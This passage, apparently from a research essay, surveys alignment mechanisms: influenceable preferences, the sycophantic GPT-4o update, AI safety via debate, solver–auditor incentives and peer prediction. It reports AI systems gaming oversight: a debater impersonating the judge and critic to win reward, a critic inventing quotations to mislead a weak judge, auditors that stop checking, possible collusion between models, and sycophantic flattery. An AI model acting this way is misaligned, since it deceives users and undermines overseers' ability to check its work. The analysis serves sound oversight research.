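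Manyika and colleagues define three properties that a good scheme should have. One, "Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility", appears to be aimed at this kind of empty agreement, and the other two concern honesty in equilibrium and the reward for effort. They propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" can satisfy all three. This is a research plan, so developers don't yet have a guarantee.

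### Preferences that the system changes

All these schemes assume that a rater's preferences are the same before and after training. Suppose the model trained by the three raters talks to the middle rater every day and gradually persuades that rater that the right level of caution is 8. In the next round of training, the honest reports are 2, 8 and 9, and the median is 8. The rule is still strategyproof, but it doesn't protect against this change because all three raters reported their preferences honestly.

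Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. (This is Micah Carroll, not the economist who studied linear contracts.) Standard reinforcement learning uses one reward function throughout. Their model adds the person's *cognitive state*, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges an outcome. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. The system's actions may change the outside world, the cognitive state or both. The designer then has to decide which of the person's reward functions to use to evaluate the result.

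In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob. In his ordinary state, he values each showing at −100. After a showing he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values the next one at +100, but if the system stops, he returns to his ordinary state. Suppose that showing him nothing is worth 0 and the system acts three times. If Bob starts in his ordinary state and the system shows him conspiracy theories every time, his rewards, as he judges them at the time, are −100, +100 and +100. The total is +100, compared with 0 for showing him nothing, so a system that maximises the total will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

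The table compares this with three of the other objectives that the researchers consider.

| How the designer judges the system | Bob starts in his ordinary state | Bob is already a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| By his preferences at each moment | Show conspiracies | Show conspiracies |
| By his final preferences | Show conspiracies | Show conspiracies |
| By his initial preferences | Show nothing | Show conspiracies |
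| It must be at least as good as doing nothing by all his possible preferences | Show nothing | Show nothing |

The last objective seems the most sensible for Bob, but less so in other cases. Suppose the system offers a child piano lessons. The child dislikes the first lesson, enjoys the later ones and loses interest if the lessons stop. If the numbers are the same as in Bob's case, the table is the same too, so an objective that protects Bob also rules out the lessons. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics alone may not identify which influence is legitimate, so somebody has to make that judgement.

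"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives, and each either allows undesirable influence in some case or is so cautious that the system can often do nothing useful. Judging outcomes by a person's initial preferences doesn't prevent the system from changing those preferences. In one example, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him in that life, although he is unhappy.

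Optimizing only for immediate rewards isn't a general solution either. It would protect Bob in his ordinary state, because influencing him increases the reward only from the third showing. But such a recommender may choose clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later. Optimizing over a longer period would discourage the clickbait, but it would also encourage the conspiracies.

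These examples are deliberately simple, and they assume that the designer knows every reward function and how the system's actions change them. The difficulty therefore remains even when the designer knows exactly what a person wants at each moment. The comparison with doing nothing is also hard in practice, because nobody knows exactly how a user's opinions would have developed without the system.

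*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people's preferences normally change. People tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. They also favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate rather than the equivalent death rate. A developer may therefore change people's feedback by asking for it, just as she may change a language model's answer by rewording the question. Kanwal and Tran propose that developers regulate how preferences develop, so that people's values remain coherent, well informed and, on reflection, their own. This aim is sensible, but it requires judging which changes people would endorse, and Carroll and colleagues found no formula for doing so.

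### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April, then took about a day, starting on 28 April, to restore the previous version.

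The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer more agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company released the model because of the users' positive response, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

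This could have happened without anyone rating strategically. A user who likes a flattering answer and clicks thumbs-up is reporting honestly, so a strategyproof way of combining the ratings wouldn't have prevented it. The episode is weaker evidence that the model changed anyone's preferences, because OpenAI's account includes no measurements of users' preferences before and after, and people may have liked flattery all along. But users rated answers after reading them, so the answers could have affected their judgement. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF for language models to judging by final preferences because training can reward a model for persuading its raters by flattery or by hiding information.

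An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help users who enjoy flattery but regret it later. It wouldn't help users like Bob, who end up satisfied because the system changed them. OpenAI also promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good. That lets the company's judgement override what users say they like, which is a choice about whose preferences count.

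### Whether to aggregate preferences at all

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Micah Carroll co-wrote, argues that preferences are the wrong target. People construct preferences from their values and reasons, and a comparison between two answers leaves those reasons out. A rater may prefer an answer because it is kind or because it is accurate, and the developer records the same click either way. A single utility function also assumes that every value can be traded against every other. Someone choosing between a job abroad and staying near elderly parents may be unable to rank the two, even if the job's salary rises slightly. If the two options had equal utility, any rise in salary would settle the choice.

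The paper also argues that optimising combined preferences is computationally intractable and gives people reasons to misreport their preferences. It proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. Different systems would have different standards, so a developer wouldn't have to fit one model to the preferences of all humanity. A user's thumbs-up would then be evidence about whether the assistant did its job, and misleading a user wouldn't be acceptable just because the user enjoyed it.

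People will disagree about standards too. In *Social Choice for AI Alignment*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) address the problem of people giving conflicting input, whether they compare answers or write general principles for a model to follow. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* argues that a developer who fits one reward function to many people's comparisons is already aggregating preferences. The usual statistical models do this badly by the standards of social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, and the paper develops alternatives that meet more of those standards. Procaccia (2026) argues that any algorithm whose decisions affect several people raises a social choice problem, which RLHF largely sidesteps. He proposes comparing systems by their effects on people's welfare instead.

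This reply is right that a decision rule is unavoidable. If three people negotiate a standard of caution and still want 2, 4 and 9, they need some way to settle on a number. Requiring unanimity is also a rule, and it favours whoever likes what happens when the talks fail. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also applies to a vote over standards, because it depends only on how people rank the options, not on whether the rankings reflect tastes or moral judgements.

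But the reply doesn't show that choices between pairs of answers are the right thing to aggregate. When people negotiate a standard for one role, such as a medical assistant, they can give reasons that a click doesn't record, and they may disagree less than they would about AI in general. The agreed standard then has to affect training. When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test that would have blocked a model's release for breaking them.

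## Debate and auditing between models

The users who rated GPT-4o's answers could at least understand them. As models take on harder work, such as long programs and legal contracts, people will have to rate answers they can't check. One family of proposals gives much of the checking to a second model and rewards it for finding faults.

The best-known method is *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two models answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A judge who knows less than either model decides who wins. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one model gains the other loses. Developers would train the models by having them debate copies of themselves.

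In one of the paper's examples, the judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point, but can assess each one once a debater raises it. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

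### One disputed step

Debate can also settle questions that would take the judge far too long to answer alone. Suppose Alice says that there are 7 prime numbers from 0 to 15, when there are 6. Under the rules, she must divide her total between the two halves of the range. Bob picks the half where her number is wrong, and she must then divide that number in the same way.

| Range in dispute | True number of primes | Alice's claim | How she divides it |
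|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 6 | 7 | 4 up to 7, and 3 from 8 |
| 8 to 15 | 2 | 3 | 1 up to 11, and 2 from 12 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 | 2 | 1 up to 13, and 1 from 14 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 | 1 | 14 is not prime, and 15 is |

The judge only has to check that Alice's numbers add up and that 15 isn't prime. If her total is wrong, her number for at least one half must be wrong too, so Bob always has an error to challenge. If she gives the right total and divides it correctly, he has no error to challenge. Twenty divisions are enough to narrow a range of about a million numbers to one.

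Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one model gives $H$ a solution, $H$ can settle any question whose solutions are easy to check. If a second model can reply, Alice wins question $q$ when

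$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

or in words, when she can make some statement $x$ that $H$ accepts whatever reply $y$ Bob makes. Each further turn adds another layer to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

This theorem assumes that both models play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that $H$ never misjudges the last statement. The paper calls the result an analogy. It also expresses the hope that both models try to tell the truth in every equilibrium, and that training can find an approximate equilibrium and stay near it. The assumption that players find the equilibrium is much stronger here than in a second-price auction. Developers could also stop holding debates after training and use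 just the first answer, but they would then be relying on the model to keep answering as if an opponent were about to reply.

The paper's one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. However, the debaters couldn't falsify the pixels they revealed, so the judge had a kind of evidence that a debate in words doesn't provide.

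### Flaws that neither side can find

Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. She argues that it has no divisor from 2 to 1,000, none from 1,001 to 2,000, and so on, but 8,051 is 83 × 97. Bob knows that she is wrong, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. To win, though, he has to lead the debate to 83 or 97. If he can't factor the number, he has to guess, and only 2 of the 8,049 candidates are right.

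A person can factor 8,051 by hand, but nobody knows an efficient way to factor the product of two random primes with hundreds of digits. Neither Alice nor Bob can find the flaw in Alice's argument, so questioning her won't reveal it. The judge can't side with Bob just because he insists there is a flaw, since he could say the same about a correct argument.

This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. It doesn't arise in the 2018 theorem, because a debater with unlimited computing power would find the factor. However, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) cites 2020 work by Beth Barnes in which such arguments emerged during experiments.

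### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her full reasoning in steps that a person could check given enough time. Bob, who can find a false step by redoing the work himself, points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The paper proves that the honest side can win with a polynomial amount of computation even if its opponent has unlimited computation. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is.

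Alice can't use her argument about a number with hundreds of digits because she would have to write out a separate division for every possible divisor, and there are too many. But the same rule also excludes a correct answer if the model can't set out its reasoning in steps that people could check.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the paper also covers a judge whose answers are partly random. At each step, Alice states the probability of each possible result, and Bob can challenge her probabilities. In this version, the conclusion must not depend too sharply on any single judgment. If every judgment's probability shifts by at most $\delta$, the conclusion's probability must shift by at most $K\delta$, for some fixed $K$.

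*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates a version of this protocol in which the judge settles a challenge by sampling the disputed step $192d^2\log 100$ times, where $d$ is about $150K$. Even when $K$ is 1, this takes millions of samples. The proof doesn't depend on keeping such constants small, so this isn't an estimate of how many samples a practical system would need, but even a constant number of judgments may be too many to collect. The paper's own result is that a debater who has to reach the correct verdict can still choose, among the winning arguments, those that serve some other aim.

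An opponent may not always be necessary. The classic theorems about how one powerful prover can convince a weak verifier fail when the reasoning relies on human judgment, because nobody can write that judgment as a formula. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless studies single-prover protocols for such reasoning.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

In *prover-estimator debate*, the 2025 proposal, Alice doesn't have to write everything out. She still divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. She gets a small starting reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's initial estimate. After that, she gains only by correctly identifying the direction of his errors.

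Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims. Both debaters know that exactly one is false, but neither knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, and gives no chance to the main claim, which needs all ten. If Alice says that his estimate for one of them is too low, and the rest of the debate reveals the truth, she gains 0.1 if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average, she gets

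$$0.9\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0.$$

Bob can therefore defeat the argument without finding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can always produce estimates that Alice can't reliably fault, using computing effort comparable to hers. The method repeatedly corrects his estimates wherever her strategy would detect an error. The effort required rises steeply with the number of subclaims in each round, and going from three to four multiplies the bound on Bob's effort by about eleven.

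An honest Alice now has a harder task. Suppose she knows that all ten subclaims are true, but Bob says that exactly one is false. This moves his estimate of each subclaim by only 0.1, yet lets him deny the main claim completely. Alice loses up to 1 on the main claim and can win back only 0.1 on the subclaim she disputes. The protocol compensates by multiplying the stakes by a factor $\rho$ in each new round, and here $\rho$ would have to be at least 10.

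The theorem therefore requires arguments to be *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\epsilon$ chance of being wrong. Suppose an argument concludes that a drug works because 8 of 12 studies found that it does. Overturning 2 of the 8 would remove the majority, and if nobody knows which 2, each of the 8 has a 1 in 4 chance of being overturned. The argument is then certain to fail even though each subclaim has only a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, so it needs a $\rho$ of 4. An argument that fails if any of its ten subclaims fails needs a $\rho$ of 10. A correct argument can lose if it is too fragile for the chosen $\rho$, but an unstable argument doesn't help a dishonest Alice win.

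Suppose that, with rare exceptions, the arguments are stable and Alice can answer every subclaim in them. Then she answers almost every question correctly in every approximate equilibrium where she commits to a strategy first and Bob responds. Bergemann and colleagues' guarantee is weaker because it also allows bad equilibria. But in debate, the incentive to be honest can be tiny. With a $\rho$ of 4 and five levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of only 1/4,096, in a game where the last round alone can be worth up to 1. Training would have to detect that difference among much larger random variations in reward.

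An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of its authors found the error and fixed it in the July 2026 version. Like earlier protocols, the paper's protocol relies on the judge to answer the final small question correctly and on training to reach the equilibrium.

### Debates between existing models

The main experiments use much simpler rules than these. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) summarise them in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In 2022, debates between people about long reading passages didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, debate helped judges when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were GPT-4.

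Two papers from 2024 reached different conclusions about debates between language models. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Akbir Khan and colleagues, found that debate helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, found more mixed results when the debaters had no such advantage.

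These studies measured whether hearing a debate helps a judge. That is a reasonable test of the protocol, but the theorems concern optimal play, and nobody had shown that these debaters played close to optimally. A poor result could mean that debate doesn't work or that the models weren't good enough at debating.

### Training models to debate

Kenton and colleagues trained a model through debate and measured whether it learned to exploit the judge. The model was in the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The model played both Alice, who solved a hard math problem, and Bob, who saw her solution and wrote a critique. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the fraction of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the remaining fraction.

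The researchers compared this with two other ways of training the model to solve the problems. In the first, the same judge scored Alice's solution without a critique. In the second, a program compared her answer with the known correct one. Only the second method used correct answers in training, but the researchers had them for every problem, so they could measure how often the judge was wrong.

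| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critique | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% | Holds |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The difference in peak accuracy is small and comes from three runs without critiques and four with them. The researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain this difference is, because they treat several attempts at one problem as independent.

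The difference after the peak matters more, because a developer who had no correct answers to check against wouldn't know when to stop training. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, Alice didn't develop these tricks, and the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones held roughly steady for much longer.

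Training may have favoured the tricks because they were easier to learn than mathematics. When the researchers cut the training data to a fifth, scores from the answer checker generalised much worse to new problems, but scores from the judge were affected far less. The researchers suggest that the judge has the same weaknesses on every question, while each problem may need different mathematics.

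### Bob's incentives

Bob's standard instructions were to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions, but his reward was higher whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer, whether or not it was correct. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did, and he behaved the same way when instructed to argue against her. He identified real gaps in some critiques and quibbled about the wording of the problem in others.

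In early experiments with no length limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers therefore penalised critiques above a limit of between 50 and 150 words, though such a limit also prevents Bob from explaining a subtle error properly. They think models trained to debate will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. In another 2026 experiment, which Kenton and colleagues describe, Wells and colleagues found that training improved the solutions but also taught the critic to mislead the judge with spurious criticisms.

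Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Bob then bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply restored her accuracy almost to the level debate had reached with the stronger judge, although her replies also relied on capital letters and accusations. In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Training still brought her to a similar peak accuracy, so the reward overrode that instruction too. They did not test whether training could correct a goal that a model had learned in earlier training, which is harder than overriding a prompt.

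A side experiment produced the most worrying result for the claim that lies are harder than refutations. When the researchers used correct answers to train Bob to classify solutions as right or wrong, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for getting the weaker judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly.

This experiment's result is encouraging for debate as a training method but provides little evidence about the theorems. The debate didn't recurse down to a single small step, and the judge had to decide whether the whole answer was correct. If she found a flaw in Alice's reasoning, she might have to solve the problem herself, because flawed reasoning can still end in the right answer. The researchers also pitted versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training against each other. Both seemed to stop improving by about 40% of the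 way through training, with no clear cycles, which is compatible with an equilibrium but doesn't show that they were playing optimally. All the problems also had known answers, while debate is meant for problems whose answers aren't known.

### Rewarding an auditor

In debate, Bob challenges every answer. *Alignment as Equilibrium Design*, the essay that treats incentives as selection pressure, describes an arrangement that requires less reviewing. A *solver* answers a question, and an *auditor* decides whether to send the answer for a full review, which might itself be a debate. Both then receive rewards that depend on the review's result.

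Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse the incentives in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. Suppose the solver gains $\Omega$ from giving a bad answer, perhaps because earlier training rewarded confident guesses, and loses $D$ if a review exposes it. The solver has reason to behave well if the auditor requests a review with a probability above $\Omega/D$. The auditor earns $g$ for catching a bad answer, pays $f$ for challenging a good one, and pays $k$ for any review. It has reason to request one only if the share of good answers is below

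$$\frac{g-k}{g+f}.$$

In equilibrium, each plays exactly the probability that makes the other indifferent. The table takes $\Omega=2$, $f=1$ and $k=1$.

| Solver's loss if caught, $D$ | Auditor's reward for a catch, $g$ | Answers reviewed | Good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 20% | 60% |
| 20 | 4 | 10% | 60% |
| 10 | 19 | 20% | 90% |

Doubling the solver's penalty doesn't increase the share of good answers, because the auditor responds by checking half as often. To increase that share, the designer has to raise the auditor's reward for catching bad answers.

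Models that learn gradually may never settle at this equilibrium. If the solver improves, the auditor has less reason to check. The solver then has more reason to guess, which makes checking worthwhile again. Agarwal and colleagues therefore have a separate program change the rewards during training and keep those that score best on the designer's own measure of value. The designer is then no longer committed to a fixed rule, and a model could exploit this if it predicted how the program would respond.

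The researchers tested this with a small coding model as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could write a test meant to expose an error. Before training, 61.9% of the solver's responses to new problems were wrong programs. Training with changing rewards reduced this to 28.6%, while training with either of two sets of fixed rewards left it at about 60%. The reduction came partly from the solver declining more often, mostly on problems it would have got wrong. When forced to answer the problems it had declined, it failed 86% of the time, compared with 58% on all problems. On a separate set of coding problems, it also gave fewer wrong answers than a solver trained with fixed rewards, but it solved fewer problems overall. Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference could be chance.

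One of the fixed reward schemes also produced the failure described in the theory. As the solver improved, the auditor almost stopped checking, and midway through training it left 99.7% of answers unchallenged. It didn't start checking again, although many answers were still wrong. This may be because an auditor that almost never checks almost never receives the reward for catching an error, so training does little to reinforce checking.

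Agarwal and colleagues suggest reviewing some unchallenged answers at random and penalising the auditor for errors it missed. This removes the auditor's benefit from staying silent if the reviews are accurate enough, but a reviewer who is better than chance may still not be accurate enough. Suppose the reviewer condemns 80% of bad answers and 20% of good ones, and the auditor sends 90% of good answers for review but only 20% of bad ones. The solver is then penalised for 18% of its good answers and 16% of its bad ones, so the rewards favour bad answers.

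The essay also assumes that the solver and auditor don't collude. A deal between them could raise both their rewards, which is impossible in a zero-sum debate. In the table's first row, if the auditor never asks for a review and the solver always gives bad answers, their combined reward is 2 higher than in equilibrium.

Even without collusion, the arrangement works only if a review can establish the truth in some cases. The coding experiment met this condition because the researchers could run each program against tests. If the review is a debate before a fallible judge, the solver's reward depends on what the judge believes, and the solver can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as Alice did when she had no opponent. More auditing doesn't help if every review repeats the same mistake. For cases that no review can settle, a developer has to hope that the model generalises as she intends,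 which the CoinRun agent failed to do.

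## Models that score each other's reports

*Peer prediction* is a method from economics designed to elicit honest answers to questions that no review can settle. The designer pays an agent according to how well its report predicts another agent's report, so she never has to find out the truth. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005. According to *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014), much of the later work concerned online reviews and reputations, where there is no objective fact to check an opinion against.

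Suppose two hospitals label the same scan as benign or malignant. If doctors at the first see signs of cancer, doctors at the second probably will too. An honest report from the first hospital therefore improves the prediction of the second's label, and a false one makes it worse.

This works only if the two hospitals have related information. If they looked at different patients, the first hospital's findings would have no bearing on the second's report, and the payment couldn't reward honesty. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on AI-assisted research in economic theory, describes such a failure. A scheme from one of its methods was meant to get honest grades through peer prediction, but it compared each grader with a statistic independent of what that grader had seen. The method's internal reviewer rejected the scheme.

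### A score for two agents

Bergemann and colleagues use peer prediction to control what agents do as well as what they report. In their example, the state of the world is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each of two agents is of type H or type L. If the state is 1, both are H. If it is 0, one is H and the other is L, with each agent equally likely to be L. Each agent knows only its own type and then chooses 0 or 1. The human gets a payoff of 1 if both choices match the state and 0 otherwise, while the agents prefer to choose 1 whatever the state.

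The human wants both agents to choose 1 when both are H, and 0 otherwise. She can't see their types, but the types have different beliefs about each other. An L-type is certain that the other agent is H, and an H-type thinks so with probability 2/3. Write $\beta_r(z)$ for the probability that type $r$ gives to the other agent's being type $z$. An agent that reports $r$ when the other reports $z$ receives the *quadratic score*

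$$2\beta_r(z)-\sum_{z'}\beta_r(z')^2.$$

For two reports of H, this is $2\times\frac23-\left(\frac49+\frac19\right)=\frac79$.

| Own report | Score if the other reports H | Score if the other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an H-type expects a score of 5/9 from reporting H and 1/3 from reporting L. An L-type expects 1 from reporting L and 7/9 from reporting H. Honesty raises either type's expected score by 2/9.

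An honest agent might still choose the wrong action, so the human forbids every action except the one she wants after those reports. When she wants an agent to choose action 1, she also subtracts 1 from its reward, which cancels its preference for that action. Only the score then influences the agents. If both are honest, their choices always match the state. Without the mechanism, both would always choose action 1 and be right half the time.

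### Any behaviour, for a large enough reward

Bergemann and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It covers any finite number of types and any behaviour that the agents are able to carry out, however much they dislike it. Each agent's possible types must hold different beliefs about the other agents. The designer multiplies the score by some number $\Lambda$, and an agent of type $t$ that reports $r$ then loses, on average,

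$$\Lambda\sum_z\bigl(\beta_t(z)-\beta_r(z)\bigr)^2.$$

An agent may also gain by lying, because the payment that cancels its preferences depends on the type it reports. The designer makes $\Lambda$ large enough to outweigh that gain. In the example, the sum is 2/9, so a $\Lambda$ of 13.5 would deter a lie that gained 3. If the two types' beliefs differed by only one percentage point, the designer would need a $\Lambda$ of 15,000 to deter the same lie.

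Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean proved a similar result for auctions in 1988, but few auctioneers could make payments that large. A developer can put any number in a reward function without spending money. Bergemann and colleagues still present the result as a benchmark, and there are good reasons not to treat it as a practical design. One is that a trained model is more likely to exploit mistakes in a very large reward.

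The designer also has to know what each type believes. Suppose an H-type actually thinks that the other agent is H with probability 0.9. It then expects 0.71 from reporting H and 0.80 from reporting L, because its true belief is closer to the belief the designer listed for L. Raising $\Lambda$ would increase the gain from this lie. A model's beliefs about other models may well depend on its prompt, as its preferences do, so a list made in one setting could be wrong in another.

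### Equilibria that carry no information

Honesty is an equilibrium in the example, but there are others. Suppose the first agent reports L and the second reports H, whatever their types. The first gets 1 and would get 7/9 by switching. The second gets 1/9 and would get −1 by switching. Neither gains by switching, even though their reports contain no information. The human makes both agents choose 0 every time and is right half the time, as she would have been without any reports.

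The agents can also ignore their types and each report H at random with probability 5/6. Either report then earns 2/3 on average, so neither agent has a reason to change. Honest agents also earn 2/3, averaged over their types, so an agent would prefer to report at random if finding out its type took any effort.

*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) gives this as one of two main reasons why people rarely use peer prediction in practice. The other is that the designer must know the agents' prior beliefs. The paper also mentions laboratory evidence that people don't always tell the truth under such schemes, perhaps partly because the schemes have several equilibria.

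Both agents would do even better by always reporting H, which gives each of them 7/9. No other pair of reports has a higher total. But this isn't an equilibrium, because either agent could switch to L and get 1, leaving the other with 1/9. Two separate agents would need a binding agreement to keep reporting H.

### Would two copies need an agreement?

If two copies of one model are certain to follow the same strategy, neither can deviate alone, so the best strategy is the one that scores highest when both follow it. Always reporting H scores 7/9, compared with 2/3 for honest reporting.

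However, the copies don't have the same information. Always reporting H raises an H-type's expected score from 5/9 to 7/9 but lowers an L-type's from 1 to 7/9. An L-type's copy is always an H-type, which has seen something different, so the L-type can report L without expecting its copy to do the same. It would report H only if it followed the plan that looked best before it learned its type. The copies may not need an agreement with each other, but each must be able to keep to that plan after learning that it lowers its own expected score.

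This argument supposes that the copies deliberate. Training could produce either result without deliberation, depending on what the developer reinforces. Suppose she reinforces each report according to its own score. When both copies almost always report H, an occasional L scores 1 instead of 7/9, so training makes L more common and the lie does not last. If she instead pairs each of several models with a copy of itself and keeps the model with the highest average score, a model that always reports H will beat an honest one.

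A badly chosen reward can also make agents approve each other's work without any deal between them. In the setting of *PROVE* (2026), an agent earns reward for judging a peer's work correctly. If the peer is right more than half the time, the agent earns the most reward by accepting the work without evidence.

### Paying for information

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) shows how to make honest reporting earn a higher score than any other equilibrium, including those in which reports carry no information. The result applies to agents with two possible signals, and it requires choosing the scoring rule carefully and slightly changing the peer-prediction method.

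Another approach pays for *mutual information*, which measures how much one report reduces uncertainty about another. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) explains two existing schemes this way. An agent can't increase the mutual information by distorting what it knows. In the two-agent example, an honest report carries about 0.12 bits of information about the other agent's honest report, while a report that is always H carries none. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) also describes a design where uninformative reports earn nothing, except perhaps for the first agent.

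A trained model may not stop giving an answer just because the answer earns nothing. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) studies training with the *Bayesian truth serum*, a related method that compares people's answers with predictions of how others will answer. In place of people, it uses several answers sampled from one model. If the answers all agree, they earn the same reward, and the training algorithm makes no update because it learns only from differences in reward within the group. Training therefore wouldn't correct a model that gives the same flattering answer every time, even though the model would gain nothing from that answer.

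Mutual information also can't distinguish the truth from a consistent code. If both agents in the example always reported the opposite of their types, their reports would be as informative as honest ones and earn as much, even though every report would be false if taken literally.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to language models. Several *participants* answer a question. Another model, the *expert*, estimates the probability of one participant's answer, $A_t$, before and after seeing another's, $A_s$. The participant that gave $A_s$ scores

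$$\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t).$$

The expert also sees how the participants answered three earlier questions. In the paper's illustration, a participant, Eve, gives a nonsensical answer about a rule of evidence. When the expert sees her answer, the log probability it assigns to another participant's answer falls from −309.0 to −325.4, so Eve loses 16.4 points. Her total is −16.7, while the other two participants score 34.9 and 33.8.

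In slides on the work, Qiu and colleagues use a geometry puzzle to explain why knowledge should help with prediction. The puzzle is to work out how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, but the obvious one is 3, and whoever set the question for an American college entrance exam in 1982 got it wrong. Someone who knows that the answer is 4 can guess that others will say 3, while someone who believes it is 3 has no similar reason to expect others to say 4.

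If everyone has the same prior and the expert reports its probabilities honestly, a participant's average score is the mutual information between its answer and the others'. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average score. This method improves on the quadratic score in the two-agent example because the expert adapts to how the participants behave. If every participant always answers H, the expert predicts H from the start and everyone scores zero.

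In the main experiment, the researchers damaged an 8-billion-parameter model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to repair it by training it to prefer the high-scoring answer to the low-scoring one in each of 120,000 pairs. The expert, SmolLM-135M, was about a sixtieth of the model's size. The table shows accuracy on questions from subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. The original model got 50.8% right.

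| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy after deceptive training | Accuracy after repair | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

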